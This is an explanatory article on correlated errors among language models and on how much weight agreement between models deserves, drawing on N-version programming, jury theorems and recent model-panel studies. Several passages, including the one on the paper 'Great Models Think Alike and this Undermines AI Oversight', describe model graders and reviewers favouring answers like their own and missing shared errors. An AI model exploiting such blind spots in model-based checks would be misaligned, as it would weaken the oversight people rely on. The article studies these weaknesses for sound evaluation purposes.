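*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), a post on Microsoft's blog by gauravanand, gives results for Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks. Microsoft says Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's research tool running Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO. It also reports that Critique beat Researcher using a single model by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The overall gain was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas.

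These figures suggest that the reviewed reports are better, but not that a second model was needed. The post doesn't name the model behind the single-model version. If it was GPT, some of the gain may come from Claude being better at these tasks, as Qwen was in the mathematics tests. Claude might then have done as well by writing the reports itself. The grader was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using a marking scheme for each task. Microsoft chose it because it was the strictest of the three graders in the DRACO paper, but it could still miss an error that the writer and the reviewer both missed.

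Model Council is more useful than Critique for a strategic decision, because Critique delivers a single finished report in which the owners can't see where GPT and Claude disagreed. With Model Council, the owners should read both recommendations before the summary, because another model writes the summary from the two reports and may play down a difference that matters to them.

### When disagreement exposes a confident error

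Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned the comparison of blind answers into a score. They wanted a way to catch self-consistent errors. They take several answers from the model under test and several from other models, and have a program rate how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, usually from 0 to 1. The score is the average similarity within the model minus the average similarity between models:

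$$D = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k,j} s\big(r_k, r^{(i)}_j\big)$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the answers from the model under test, $r^{(i)}_1, \dots, r^{(i)}_n$ are the answers from the $i$-th of $m$ other models, and $s$ is the similarity of two answers. A high $D$ means the tested model's answers are much more similar to each other than to the other models' answers.

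Hamidieh and colleagues add $D$ to the model's inconsistency with itself, which is 1 minus the average similarity within the model. The table gives three invented examples.

| Case | Similarity within the model | Similarity between models | Inconsistency with itself | $D$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answer, others agree | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Steady answer, others differ | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
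| Answer keeps changing | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Someone who only repeats the question can't tell the top two cases apart. The total gives the same warning for a steady answer that the other models contradict as for an answer that keeps changing. The total can be calculated as 1 minus the similarity between models, because the similarity within the model cancels out when the two parts are added.

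The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks that included answering questions, translation, summarising and school mathematics. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model. They judged each score by its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over the five models, the total score had a higher AUROC on every task. The gains were largest on questions that required combining several documents (0.15), questions within a conversation (0.14) and translation from German (0.13). Among the 5% of answers on which the models were most consistent with themselves, the wrong answers still had clearly higher values of $D$ than the right ones.

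The method also worked on two larger but now old models. On a set of short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The practical benefit was modest. If a user discards the worst-scoring fifth of the answers, using the total score instead of self-consistency alone raised the share of correct answers among the rest from 66.2% to 69.2% on questions that combined several documents. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it lowered that share from 75.0% to 73.0%.

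Hamidieh and colleagues found that the score works best when a question has one right answer. Models that know the answer give similar responses, while models that don't tend to make different mistakes. The score does worse on tasks such as summarising, where two good answers can have little in common. Strategic advice has the same problem, since two reports can recommend the same strategy for different reasons and in a different order. The owners should therefore compare short answers to narrow questions, such as which of three strategies to choose or how long copying a design would take, and use the full reports to understand any differences.

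*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested ways of choosing among candidate answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2. On all seven question sets, choosing the answer that models from other families agreed on worked better than asking DeepSeek to judge its own candidates.

### Why separate developers make the same mistakes

Agreement between two models is convincing only if they would probably not have made the same mistake. From the late 1970s, some engineers made a similar assumption about people when they proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and accepting the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, they would almost never fail together.

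John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

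The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right output on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The students hadn't copied each other, and programs from different universities shared failures. Several students had independently made the same mistake about a difficult piece of geometry. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

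Supporters of the method objected to the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. In the original paper, they had concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable together than the assumption of independence predicts, not that such versions are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same error. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but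 calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points are nearly in a line.

Using a different tool reduced this overlap only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs written with the same coding tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs written with different tools.

Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice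 of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so consulting another model helps more than telling one model to play five different experts.

The students shared a difficult problem and perhaps some textbooks. Language models have more in common than that.

**Web data.** Different developers train their models on collections of text that overlap heavily. If hundreds of websites repeat a false figure for how much buyers spend on a kitchen, models from several companies may learn it. Models that search the web can also find the same false page when they answer, even if their training differed. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their score can be too low when all the models have similar training data, because the models then agree on wrong answers.

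**Feedback.** Developers also train their models partly on human approval. If raters at different companies like the same things, such as a balanced tone or a fashionable strategy, the models will learn to give the same advice. This may partly explain why the seven models that Rogelberg describes preferred the same side of so many business dilemmas.

Some developers take a model that another company has released and train it further for a particular purpose. A "kitchen business adviser" and a "retail strategist" may both be adapted from the same base model and retain most of its errors.

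**Distillation.** A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can learn the stronger model's mistakes along with its skills, even if it has a different design and owner. Users usually can't tell how much of a model's training was done this way, because few companies publish all their training data.

These connections affect reviews as well as blind answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models accept wrong answers too readily when they check their own work or the work of another model in the same family. The more closely the two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a checker in another family.

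### Choosing the second opinion

The furniture maker's owners should first find out which model each product uses, since brand names can be misleading. Someone who puts a question to ChatGPT and then has Microsoft's Researcher draft a report with GPT has used OpenAI's models both times. A better second model is one from a different developer, built on a different base model. The researchers behind the disagreement score tried more complicated ways to assemble a varied group, but Hamidieh told MIT EECS that taking models from different companies worked best.

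The second model also has to be good at checking answers, which general test scores don't reliably predict. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed answers by Claude Haiku 5.5, of which 786 were right.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
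|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 corrected slightly more errors, but it changed so many right answers to wrong ones that the user would have done better without a review. The owners can run a small version of this test on old questions from their own business whose answers they now know, such as how a past price rise affected orders. They should include sound drafts as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every error without helping them tell good drafts from bad.

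Giving the second model different evidence can matter as much as choosing a different model. If both models rely on the same market report, they will probably repeat its mistakes. The owners could give one model their sales records and notes from customer enquiries, and give the other trade statistics. If the models then agreed, a single bad source would be a less likely explanation. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, though, so the owners should also ask both models the question once using the same facts.

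Some errors can be found only by going back to the source. Bui and Mai give an example involving 48 reports on how well forecasts had predicted electricity demand in Singapore. A language model had planned the calculations, run them and written the reports. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the final figure: keeping the one the model quoted in its report, or copying the result of its latest calculation. The two figures matched in 43 reports. When the researchers recalculated everything from the original measurements, they found that each method was right in only eight reports, so at least 35 of the 43 matching figures were wrong. If the model had chosen the wrong calculation, both methods passed on the same error.

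The owners can apply this to any part of the advice that doesn't need a language model. They can use a spreadsheet to check whether the profit margin survives a 10% rise in timber prices. A kitchen fitter who works for several local firms can tell them how soon a popular design appears in rivals' showrooms. The fitter may be wrong, and may have read the same trade magazines that the models were trained on, but also has direct experience of several hundred kitchens. If the owners display one distinctive kitchen beside a cheaper one for a month and count the enquiries, they will have evidence about their own customers that was not available to either model.

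## Measuring how often different models make the same mistake

Suppose the furniture maker's owners ask two models whether distinctive kitchens will earn more than cheap ones, and both say yes. Each model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions like this one. The strength of their agreement as evidence depends on the error correlation, which measures how closely the two models' errors are linked, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always wrong on the same questions).

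Let $p$ be each model's chance of being right and $\rho$ the error correlation. Then

$$P(\text{both right}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{both wrong}) = (1-p)^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The models agree in both cases, so the chance that an agreed answer is right is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. With $p = 0.7$, that is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.49 + 0.21\rho}{0.58 + 0.42\rho}$$

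| Error correlation | Both right, per 1,000 questions | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 90 | 420 | 84% | 2.3 |
| 0.39 | 572 | 172 | 256 | 77% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 658 | 258 | 84 | 72% | 1.1 |

Moving from the top row to the middle one turns 164 disagreements into agreements, of which 82 are right and 82 are wrong. This even split lowers the overall share of agreements that are right. At a correlation of 0.8, a second yes adds only two points to the owners' existing trust.

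Error correlation doesn't weaken disagreement as evidence the way it weakens agreement. If two equally accurate models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so confidence in either should fall to 50% whatever the correlation. But models with a high error correlation rarely disagree, so users rarely get this warning.

### From two advisers to a panel

The usual argument for asking many advisers is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If every voter is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 95% with fifteen. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less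 accurate. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority of a group of nine is right 27% of the time.

Voters are independent if one being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Language models can fail this condition even if they never see each other's answers. Models that are right 70% of the time overall may be right only 20% of the time on questions where they were all trained on misleading text. On those questions, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

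Statisticians measure the loss with the effective number of votes, which is how many fully independent voters would carry as much information as a given panel of correlated ones. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. If each of $k$ errors has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between pairs is $\bar\rho$, the average of the errors has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

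The average of $n$ independent errors would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

Two advisers with a correlation of 0.39 count as $2/1.39 = 1.4$ independent votes. As the panel grows, the number of independent votes approaches $1/\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between advisers. At a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand models would count as fewer than 2.6.

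### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

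$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18 \text{ votes}$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that the majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

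Agreement was still informative. The verdict was right on 90.9% of the 319 pairs where the judges were unanimous, compared with 63.1% of those where at least one judge dissented. These figures give unanimity a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, which is useful evidence but far weaker than nine matching votes seem to provide. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%.

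Changing the prompts helped little. Rewording them or reversing the order of the labels left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another. People don't err independently either. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentences tested, about twice as many as the models.

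Newer models also seem to share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known labels. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. On 300 questions about which response people preferred in a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average model.

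### When wrong models choose the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong but pick different options. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. They used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

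When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One pair of models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

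More accurate models overlapped more. On Helm, a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 more points of overlap, while a shared developer added only about 2. On Hugging Face, a shared developer and a shared architecture mattered more, each adding about 7 points. Some of this overlap may be harmless. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may give the same nearly correct answers without sharing a particular misconception.

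The overlap makes a second model too lenient as a reviewer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this method overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct when they matched the marking model's own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure that also uses how confident the models were. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities. They then subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

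$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 70% on four-option questions. By chance, they would agree on the right answer $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of the time and on one of the three wrong ones $0.3 \times 0.3 / 3 = 3\%$ of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, $\kappa_p = 0.24/0.48 = 0.5$.

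Nine models then graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Some of those higher marks were deserved, since good models resemble other good models, but the preference remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The researchers also found that similarity rose with capability across 130 models, even between models from different developers.

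*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of the models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though questions that only one or two models missed may inflate that figure.

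The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and their majority vote scored nearly ten points higher. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 98%. The best model was more accurate than the vote, but identifying it required an answer key. Manrique and colleagues also found that some of the hardest questions were unfair, because they depended on a document the models didn't have or on a ruling issued after their training.

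### Which pairs fail together

If some pairs of models share fewer errors than others, the owners would like to know which ones before asking their question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a warning sign in the models' ordinary writing. They collected about 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much two models' replies had in common by compressing them, much as a computer does when it makes a zip file:

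$$\text{distance} = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the size of text $x$ after compression, and $xy$ is texts $x$ and $y$ joined. If $x$ and $y$ each compress to 10 kilobytes and $xy$ compresses to 15, the distance is 0.5, because the compressor used patterns that the texts share. If $xy$ compresses only to 20 kilobytes, the distance is 1.

The researchers then tested all 703 pairs on ten unrelated sets of questions. They measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, and corrected for chance. The corrected figure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. How similar the replies were in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139).

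The effect is real but weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for capability and meaning. It also depends on a correction that the owners couldn't easily make at home. Tieman and Markou scrambled the characters in each reply to measure how much of the distance came from the mix of characters alone, then removed that part. Without this step, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more failures.

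A low correlation isn't enough to make a model a good second adviser. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading commercial models and small open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download), but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. The table applies the two-adviser calculation to a first model that is right 92% of the time. Because the accuracies differ, the calculation uses $\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)p_2(1-p_2)}$ instead of $\rho\,p(1-p)$.

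| Second model | Right | Error correlation | How often they disagree | First model right if they agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 6% | 95% | 50% |
| A small open-weight model | 66% | 0.07 | 35% | 94% | 87% |

The small model flags problems in a third of the answers, usually mistakenly. The other leading model rarely flags any, but the owners should take the ones it does flag seriously. For someone with one question and one second opinion, the second model's accuracy matters at least as much as its independence.

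### When the outcome inflates the correlation

Models' errors seem to be even more strongly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models, and Spiro concluded that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

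That figure overstates how far the models share mistakes, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two people might forecast the toss of a fair coin, one giving heads a 52% chance and the other 47%. If the coin lands heads, their errors are −0.48 and −0.53. If it lands tails, they are +0.52 and +0.47. The errors rise and fall together, although one person guessed slightly too high and the other slightly too low.

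The problem becomes clear if we split the error in two. Let $f$ be the forecast, $o$ the outcome and $q$ the event's true chance:

$$f - o = (f - q) + (q - o)$$

The first part is the forecaster's mistake. The second part is luck, and it is identical for everyone who forecasts the same event. If two forecasters' mistakes are unrelated, their errors still correlate at

$$\frac{V_{\text{luck}}}{V_{\text{luck}} + V_{\text{mistake}}}$$

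where $V$ is the variance of each part. For a coin toss, the variance of the luck is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If the mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01, and the correlation is $0.25/0.26 = 0.96$. Smaller mistakes push it even higher, so two nearly perfect forecasters would look like copies of each other.

Spiro's other results allow a rough correction for luck. After removing each model's average bias, the variance of its errors was about 0.16. The correlation was 0.77, so two models shared about 0.125 of that variance. The human forecasters on Metaculus had a Brier score (average squared error) of 0.084. Their score includes all the luck plus their own mistakes, so luck can account for at most 0.084. Subtracting 0.084 from both the shared and the total variance leaves about 0.04 out of 0.08, a correlation of roughly 0.5. If luck accounts for less, the corrected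 correlation is between 0.5 and 0.77.

It could also be below 0.5. The models saw only each question's title and background, while the people on Metaculus could follow the news until the question closed, so more of the outcome was unpredictable from what the models had. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. The owners shouldn't put 0.77 into the two-adviser formula. Spiro's comparison with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters is fair only if the human figure comes from equally unpredictable questions.

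The same flaw can appear wherever researchers subtract a shared number from both models' answers. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error against a human rating. The errors of models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, but any quirk in the human rating would affect both models' errors.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a better-corrected example. It tested 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 quantities that people can only guess at roughly, and measured the errors in powers of ten. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, partly because all the models tended towards a number around a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. The size of the true answer therefore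 affected every model's errors. With that trend removed and less weight on extreme cases, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69.

In this study, most of the correlation remained after the correction, and because of it, averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Combining five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with their separate teams, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Letting copies of a model discuss their answers for three rounds reduced the spread among the answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

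### Why one study found so little overlap

These correlations seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model shared only 9.6% of the first one's self-consistent errors. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies counted different things.

In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 1,000 open-ended questions. A is wrong on 300, including 100 self-consistent errors, and B is wrong on 250. Both are wrong on 150, and on 60 of those they give the same wrong answer. On 10 of A's self-consistent errors, B also gives A's wrong answer every time.

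| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B consistently repeats A's self-consistent error (Tan and colleagues) | 10 out of 100 | 10% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 60 out of 150 | 40% |
| Error correlation (Kohli) | $(0.15 - 0.3 \times 0.25)/\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}$ | 0.38 |

The same pair of models can therefore produce one reassuring figure and two worrying ones. The first measure includes all the questions that B got right, and counts B as sharing the error only if B repeats it in every sample. The second leaves out every question that either model got right.

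The question format also affects how often models make the same mistake. Two models that get a multiple-choice question wrong have only a few wrong options to pick from, and one is often more tempting than the rest. Tan and colleagues used open answers, which leave far more ways to be wrong. Models therefore give the same wrong answer less often, but they don't necessarily fail on the same questions less often. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, put the same difficult science questions to models with and without the options. Every model was wrong on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%) without the options, and on none with them. Options allow lucky guesses, and with dozens of models at least one usually guesses right. A panel of five language models marked the open answers, so some of the marks may be wrong.

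The studies also tested different models. Tan and colleagues compared two older models of very different sizes. Kim and colleagues found the most overlap among accurate models, and Hossain and colleagues' correlation of 0.56 comes from three of the strongest models in their study. For two leading models today, 9.6% is probably too optimistic, even on trivia.

The owners can learn more from whether two models agree if they ask an open question, such as "How should we compete?", instead of a yes-or-no question, such as "Should we compete on design?" Two wrong models always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, but they can give different answers to an open one. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.39. If one is wrong, the other is also wrong 57% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, an answer they agree on is then right 77% of the time. On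 an open question where two wrong models match only 40% of the time, that figure rises to 89%. Open questions are better for this comparison as long as the models don't become much less accurate without the options.

### Estimating the correlation

The owners can measure the error correlation for their own two models on questions with known answers.

1. They write questions that resemble the real one, such as whether orders fell in the three months after a past price rise, and include only the facts they had at the time.
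2. They get a blind answer to each question from both models, in fresh sessions.
3. They count how many questions each model got wrong ($w_1$ and $w_2$) and how many both got wrong ($b$), out of $n$.
4. They calculate

$$\rho = \frac{n\,b - w_1 w_2}{\sqrt{w_1(n-w_1)\,w_2(n-w_2)}}$$

If each model is wrong on 60 of 200 questions, and both are wrong on 34, the correlation between their errors is $(6{,}800 - 3{,}600)/8{,}400 = 0.38$. Chance could easily move this estimate anywhere between 0.24 and 0.52. Across that range, the probability that an answer is right when both models agree would fall only from 79% to 75%. With 50 questions, it would range from about 82% to 73%. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes also stabilized after about 200 questions.

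Measuring the correlation between very accurate models' errors takes more questions. If each model is wrong on only 10 of 200 questions, one more shared error changes the correlation by about 0.1.

The answer key also has to be right. If it is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong. Suppose two models err independently on 5% of questions, but 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. Counting those cases as errors produces a correlation of about 0.28 instead of 0. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad labels or bad questions caused most of the recorded errors on most of the popular tests it checked. Wrong keys may also explain part of the extra overlap among accurate models. The effect is smaller for weaker models, since most of their recorded errors are real. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the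 labels at random, the correlation among their ten open-weight judges only rose from 0.208 to 0.226.

The owners should therefore recheck every question that both models got wrong in the same way. Larger projects can search for suspicious labels automatically. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that flags questions based on the pattern of many models' answers. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

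With three or more models, the owners should also count how often all of them are wrong on the same question. Chen proves that pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine this. Suppose three models each get four of eight questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on exactly two. Every pairwise correlation is then 0, but all three models could be wrong together on zero, one or two questions. On a set of mathematics problems, Chen's 67 models were all wrong 5.2% of the time, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations.

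### Why uncheckable questions may be different

Some evidence suggests that a measured correlation carries over from one kind of question to another, though it comes only from questions with accepted answers. Kohli's nine judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes on each of the four sets of questions that used the standard instructions, even though the majority's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%.

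The correlation may well be higher on questions whose answers cannot be checked. When models get a fact wrong, users and developers can notice and correct it. Nobody can do that for uncheckable advice, so models may go on sharing whatever preference they picked up in training. This is consistent with the seven models favouring the same side of most business dilemmas. In Kohli's test, unanimity partly identified the easy questions, which most models got right, but when models all recommend the same strategy, it might only be because that strategy is fashionable.

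However, a detailed strategy can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models that are both wrong might make different mistakes. This helps only if the owners compare the details as well as the recommendation.

If the owners disagree about what counts as success, the error correlation may be undefined, because a recommendation can be right for one owner and wrong for another. The owners would have to choose a goal before they could count errors.

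What the owners can always measure is how often the two models agree. For two-option questions, this gives a rough estimate of what agreement is worth without an answer key. Suppose the models agree on a share $A$ of similar dilemmas and are equally accurate. Whenever they disagree, one of them is right, so each is right in half of the disagreements. They must therefore both be right on a share $p - (1-A)/2$ of the questions, and

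$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p - (1-A)/2}{A}$$

The owners still have to assume a value for $p$. If they think each model is right 70% of the time, and the two agree on 90 of 100 dilemmas, agreement raises their trust in an answer to only 72%. If the models agree on just 60, agreement raises that trust to 83%. The owners can write the dilemmas in an afternoon, changing the company's size, debts and customers each time.

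## Applying the checks to strategic and value questions

The furniture maker's owners had to assume how often each model is right before they could work out how much weight to give agreement between the two. Whether they can test that assumption depends on the question. "Will we sell at least 200 kitchens in 2027?" is a forecast, and the owners will know the answer by early 2028. "Would distinctive designs earn more than low prices?" is a strategic choice, and the company will never try the option it rejects. "How much profit should we give up to keep the factory open?" is a value question, which no outcome can settle.

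| Question | Can anyone measure how often models get it right? | What agreement between models can mean | What consistent answers can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that will resolve | Yes, on similar past questions | The answer is more likely to be right | The forecaster is more likely to be accurate |
| Strategic choice | Only for the forecasts behind it | Good judgement, or a shared fashion | The advice rests on one picture of the company, which may be false |
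| Value question | No, unless someone first chooses the values | Most people agree, or the models had similar training | The model has a stable position |

Forecasts are much easier to check because they can be compared with what happens. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked models which project in each pair would raise more. They compared the answers with the totals after the campaigns closed. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human evaluator. Combining several models did no better than using the best one alone.

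An earlier study found a correlation of 0.52 between a model's ratings of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. Csaszar and colleagues point out that this could mean either that both sets of ratings were accurate or that both reflected the same biases, because the study had no outcomes to compare the ratings with.

The Kickstarter result may not carry over to strategy. A campaign succeeds by appealing to many people, so a model that has learned what is popular has an advantage. The same knowledge could lead it to misjudge a strategy that works only because few rivals follow it.

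### Seven models and one fashionable strategy

Rogelberg describes a study of business dilemmas that Romasanta, Thomas and Levina published in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven choices that companies faced in the study: exploring new fields or exploiting existing strengths, central or local control, short or long term, competition or collaboration, radical or incremental change, distinctive or cheap products, and automating jobs or assisting the people who do them.

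The researchers varied the form of the question and the kind of company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate. On most tensions, better prompts and detailed descriptions of the company did little to weaken the models' shared preference. The models differed noticeably on only one tension, where ChatGPT tended to favour exploring new fields while others leaned towards existing strengths.

The study had no answer key, so it can't show how many of these recommendations were wrong. Suppose a model recommends distinctiveness to a share $a$ of companies, and distinctiveness is really the better strategy for a share $q$. The model must then be wrong about at least

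$$|a - q|$$

of them. If $a$ is 95% and $q$ is 60%, that is at least 35% of the companies. If $q$ is also 95%, the model could be right about every one. Nobody knows $q$.

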